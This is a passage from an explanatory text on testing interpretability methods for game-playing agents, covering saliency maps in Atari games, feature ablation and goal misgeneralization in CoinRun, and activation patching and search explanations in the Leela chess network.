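Some claims were too vague to test. One paper said that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, which would be hard to disprove by experiment. Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim state which objects are bright on the saliency map, what the agent has learned to recognize, and what behavior results.

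Blurring part of the screen changes the pixels without changing the game, and can produce an image that the game would never show. It is better to change the game itself while preserving whatever the claim is about, for example by mirroring the layout from left to right. A careless change can alter other things that matter, as when moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

The mirror test is exact in chess when neither side can castle, because the rules then treat left and right alike. Poupart's position and its mirror image are therefore the same problem, with Re1+ becoming Rd1+. If the network scores the check highly because of where the pieces stand relative to each other, the mirrored position should give similar scores and a mirrored map. A large difference would mean the particular squares also matter.

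### Three claims about Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using an actor-critic agent and versions of the games in which they could place every object.

The first claim tested was the popular one that Breakout agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. Greydanus and colleagues had also seen the tunnel area light up. The test shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels in general, the tunnel should have stayed about equally bright on the saliency map. Instead, it became fainter when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern. The brightness therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was. This is evidence against a general tunnel detector, but testing whether the agent aims at tunnels would require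 counting where it sends the ball.

In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of passages and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place on a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues reset the display to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent did worse, usually because it died early, so it depended on the display. However, the brightness of the score changed over time almost as it did in normal play. For gradient maps, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was only 0.26 to 0.29. The maps correctly marked the score as important, but they gave little indication of how much harm a false score would do.

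Enemies near the player also seemed brighter on the maps than distant ones, as if the agent had learned to watch for close enemies. Over 1,000 frames, however, the relation between distance and brightness was weak at best, which was enough to cast doubt on that impression. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or farther away, the relation almost disappeared, and for gradient maps the measured effect was zero. The agent may still avoid nearby enemies, but the maps don't support that explanation.

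### Making a CoinRun agent blind to buzzsaws

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the right end of the level. The game generates each level at random, and the coin is the only reward. In 2020, a research team trained an actor-critic agent with a shared trunk on CoinRun. The agent's value head estimates the probability of getting the coin, with a slight discount for delay.

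The team applied integrated gradients to the third of the network's five convolutional layers rather than to the pixels. This layer has 32 numbers, called channels, at each location. The team combined them into a few directions, each responding mainly to one kind of object, such as buzzsaws, coins or enemies moving left. The resulting map shows what kind of object the network has detected, where it is, and whether it raises or lowers the value estimate.

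To test these labels, the team edited the network's weights. If h is the list of channel values at one location and v is the direction for buzzsaws, the edit replaces h with

h′ = h − [(v · h) / (v · v)] v,

which removes the part of h that lies along v. With only two channels, for example, h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0) would give h′ = (0, 4). The team built this step into the weights of the next layer, so the later layers no longer received anything from the buzzsaw direction. They made a second network with the direction for left-moving enemies removed, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

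| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made the agent fail because of buzzsaws about 34 times as often but barely changed other failures. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies mainly caused collisions with those enemies. Collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, possibly because enemies can turn around.

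This is strong evidence that the team had labelled the directions correctly. The team found the buzzsaw direction by explaining the value estimate, but the failures came from the agent's actions, which the policy head chooses, so both heads must use information from this part of the trunk. The experiment is weaker evidence that individual colours on a map are accurate, for example that a particular buzzsaw lowered the value estimate by the amount shown.

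The edited agent could still detect many buzzsaws. When the team made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed because of them in 32.20 percent of levels. The edit caused only about 39 percent as many of these failures, and repeating it never raised that figure above about 50 percent without harming other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the map did not reveal. An attribution can therefore identify something the agent uses and still omit much of what it relies on.

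Some signs on the maps were also puzzling. For example, one buzzsaw had positive and negative attribution side by side. The team's best guess was that credit can be split arbitrarily between features that usually occur together. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of a level comes into view, and the end always has both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its estimates would be the same on every training level.

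### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, which separated it from the wall. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

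An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. According to *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 percent. The difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than the comparison predicted, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

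More varied training largely solved the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, reports that agents trained on levels with the coin somewhere in the rightmost fifth learned to find coins anywhere.

The maps of the 2020 agent had suggested the opposite, because they marked the coin as raising the value estimate. A mistake by the network supported this reading. In one frame, the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent when the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin. But when Langosco's team ran the same agent on levels where the coin had been moved, the agent also ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it.

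The map may well have been accurate for the value estimate on ordinary levels. We can compare three rules for raising the value estimate, where c is 1 if a coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and w is defined the same way for the end wall.

| Amount added to the value | Derivative for the coin, beside the wall | Effect of a coin away from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03c | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.03w | 0 | 0 |
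| 0.03cw | 0.03 | 0 |

All three rules add 0.03 at the end of every training level, so training doesn't favor any of them. The coin's derivative on an ordinary level can rule out the second rule, but it can't distinguish the first from the third. The wall's derivative can, because it is zero under the first rule and 0.03 under the third, but a reader who looks only at the coin would miss this. Under the third rule, the map correctly highlights the coin on every familiar level, but the coin has no effect on other levels.

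When Langosco's team drew the 2020 agent's object maps for levels with a moved coin, the coin generally got no positive attribution, which would fit the third rule. But those levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun than the one the agent trained on, so the coin's position wasn't the only change. The team also chose the directions for the maps using the new levels, so a weaker coin direction could have been left out while still having some effect.

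Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, and recorded their agent's value estimate for each. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They also drew gradient maps of this agent's value estimate, with the same absolute-maximum scaling as Poupart's. The end wall was at least as bright as the coin, but the coin also lit up in some frames. They found the signs hard to interpret and relied only on the size of the values. From the maps alone, the wall seemed to matter more, but they could not rule out that the coin mattered too. The image comparison gave a much clearer answer.

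### When the policy and the value favour different things

In another test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. If the agent acted to keep its value estimate high, it should have stayed there or come back. In all 114 runs where it reached the wall, it kept going right. The policy had apparently learned to move right and the value head to give high estimates at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin itself.

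Such a mismatch is possible because the value head doesn't choose the actions. In this type of agent, the value estimate is used during training to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. During play, the program picks actions from the policy head's probabilities and can ignore the value head altogether. As long as reaching the wall, moving right and getting the coin always went together, both heads could do their jobs well without agreeing on which of these mattered. (Training episodes also ended at the coin, so the policy had no experience of what to do beyond the wall.)

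A map of the value estimate can therefore be accurate and still lead readers to infer the wrong goal for the agent. The same caution applies to Maia and, to a lesser degree, to Leela. Training links Leela's two heads more closely, but the policy head still scores moves without using the value head's output.

### Activation patching in Leela

Changing the game can show that an explanation is wrong, but it doesn't show how the network gets from input to output. Activation patching tests the intermediate steps by replacing some of the network's internal values with values from a run on a different position. Jenner and colleagues used it to test whether a Leela network represents future moves.

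The network is a transformer with 15 layers, and every layer has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. A patching experiment uses a chess puzzle and a slightly altered version, for example with one pawn added, in which the original solution no longer works.

1. Run the network on the altered position and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the original position, but replace the values for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
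3. Let the remaining layers continue as usual, and record how far the log-odds of the correct move fall.

A large fall means the replaced values held information the network needed to find the move. Jenner and colleagues wanted alterations that only a careful player would notice, so they chose ones that changed the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected a much weaker network. They also selected 22,500 puzzles that the strong network solved and the weak one did not.

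In one puzzle, White plays a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. Patching had the most effect at the altered square in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers, and at g6, where the knight lands, in the last layers.

The same pattern held across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. This effect averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

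Patching keeps the board fixed and changes the information the network has computed about h4. Because it tests one layer at a time, it can also show at which layers that information matters. An input map can't provide this evidence, because its value for h4 would describe the effect of changing what stands on h4 now, added up over every route through the network.

Jenner and colleagues traced part of the route to one attention head in layer 12, which often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting just the weight for that pair to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and usually lowered them more than setting all the other weights to zero did. A small model trained on the network's internal values correctly identified the third move's destination in 92 percent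 of puzzles, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

The results were similar for the win estimate and the move, as one would expect with a shared trunk. However, one head in layer 14 was important for the win estimate but not for the move. Patching can therefore show where the computations for the two outputs start to differ, which a pair of input maps can't.

They also found that changing the earlier positions in the history planes usually had little effect on Leela's output, but sometimes had a large effect for no clear reason. They therefore fine-tuned the network to work from the current position alone, which didn't make it weaker. Anyone who maps an unmodified Leela network has to account for this occasional sensitivity.

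In Poupart's position, the rook's third move lands on a1, so patching that square would directly test the mating sequence. If it lowered the odds of Re1+ far more than patching other empty squares did, the network would probably be using information about the mate. A weak effect would be harder to interpret, because the three moves in this line land on different squares, and Jenner and colleagues found weaker effects in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. Their results come from difficult puzzles that Leela had solved, and don't show that it looks ahead in every position.

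### Further look-ahead, and solutions that Leela discards

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's destination had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, but the evidence for the seventh move was weaker. The head that Jenner and colleagues had found in layer 12 was especially important for checkmates, and another head in the same layer was more active in other puzzles.

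Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good moves about equal probability. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so the network seems to process more than one continuation. But Cruz could not determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Other chess networks also have specialised parts. The attention head in Maia-3 that made little difference to pawn forks had a large effect in hundreds of knight forks. Switching it off in those positions lowered the move's logit by 2.78, while switching off any other head in that layer lowered it by no more than 0.14.

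Such a mechanism may not determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read move probabilities from every layer of the same Leela network by switching off the later layers and passing the result to the policy head. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

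The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the final output gave the correct move a probability of 5.8 percent, and setting the single attention weight in layer 12 to zero reduced this to 1.0 percent. The network had computed information that favoured the mate but still chose another move.

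Sandmann and colleagues blame a learned preference for safe play. The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of these puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. To test their explanation, they shifted the internal values in layer 13 so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, although it failed some puzzles it had solved before. Shifts in random directions helped much less. These results support their explanation, but they measured safety with the handwritten rules of an old version of Stockfish, and the network's own preference may be slightly different.

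The two heads often disagreed in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the value head on the positions after the correct move and after the policy head's choice. In 97.0 percent of cases, it gave the correct move the higher chance of winning. An explanation of one head's output therefore can't be assumed to explain the other's.

### Explaining a move chosen by search

A complete engine adds a search and chooses its move by visit counts, which depend on the network's outputs for many positions, so neither head's map explains the move the engine plays. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a blog post by the developer of lczerolens, notes that the search and the network together can be harder to interpret than the network alone.

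In an example position with two moves, the policy head gives a quiet move a probability of 0.9 and a sacrifice 0.1. The positions that follow the quiet move have an average value of 0.1, and those that follow the sacrifice average 0.9. The table shows how the search formula from the first section would divide 800 visits, with the constant c set to 1.5, the averages held fixed, and a move's average counted as zero before its first visit.

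| Change to the search | Quiet move | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 753 |
| Both moves given a probability of 0.5 | 25 | 775 |
| Average value after the sacrifice lowered to 0 | 772 | 28 |
| Probability of the sacrifice lowered to 0.001 | 800 | 0 |

The engine plays the sacrifice although the policy head gives the quiet move a much higher probability. A map of the top logit would explain a move the engine didn't play. A map of the sacrifice's logit would explain why the network gave the sacrifice a probability of 0.1, but raising that probability to 0.5 makes little difference to the engine's choice. The choice depends mainly on how the network evaluates the positions after the sacrifice, and a value map of the current position doesn't show those evaluations.

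The last row is an exception. The policy head gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.001, so the search never tries it, and this low probability is the main reason the engine misses the move. A policy map can help explain why a search never tried a move, even if it can't explain why the search chose a move after examining the alternatives.

The network's first choice and the final move also differ in real searches. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on the puzzles that the policy head had got wrong. On average, 93.1 percent of the visits went to the correct move, which was the most-visited move in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. In almost all of these positions, a map of the policy head's top move would have explained a move that the search did not choose.

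In Poupart's position, part of the explanation would lie outside the network. Once a search reaches the mate on a1, the program gets the result from the rules of chess and doesn't need a value estimate. No map of the network could attribute that result to the pieces, because the network didn't produce it. The sequence of moves would explain the choice better than any such map.

To explain a searched move in general, one would first have to attribute its lead over the main rival, measured in visits or in average value. That lead has several possible sources:

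- the policy probabilities, at the current position and later ones, that decided which lines the search examined
- the value estimates of the positions it reached
- any results supplied by the rules

The user could test each source by changing it and running the whole search again, as in the table. If these tests show that one later position accounts for most of the lead, a value saliency map of that position can help explain why the network rated it so highly.

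The averaged value gradients that Mandai and Kaneko used in Go cover only the second source. The number of visits has no useful derivative, because it is a whole number and the chosen move changes abruptly. Removing a piece and repeating the search covers all three sources without a derivative, but it requires one full search for every piece.

Researchers can also explain the search from its own records. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to answer users' questions about a decision. The system classifies the question and checks whether the search tree contains enough evidence to answer it. If not, it extends the search in the relevant part of the tree. The language model then writes an explanation based on visit counts, value estimates and information about risk. In chess, such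 an explanation could identify the reply that refutes a rival move, which neither head's map can do. But the records contain only the network's outputs, so explaining why the network gave a later position a high value would still require a map, a patching experiment or a change to that position.
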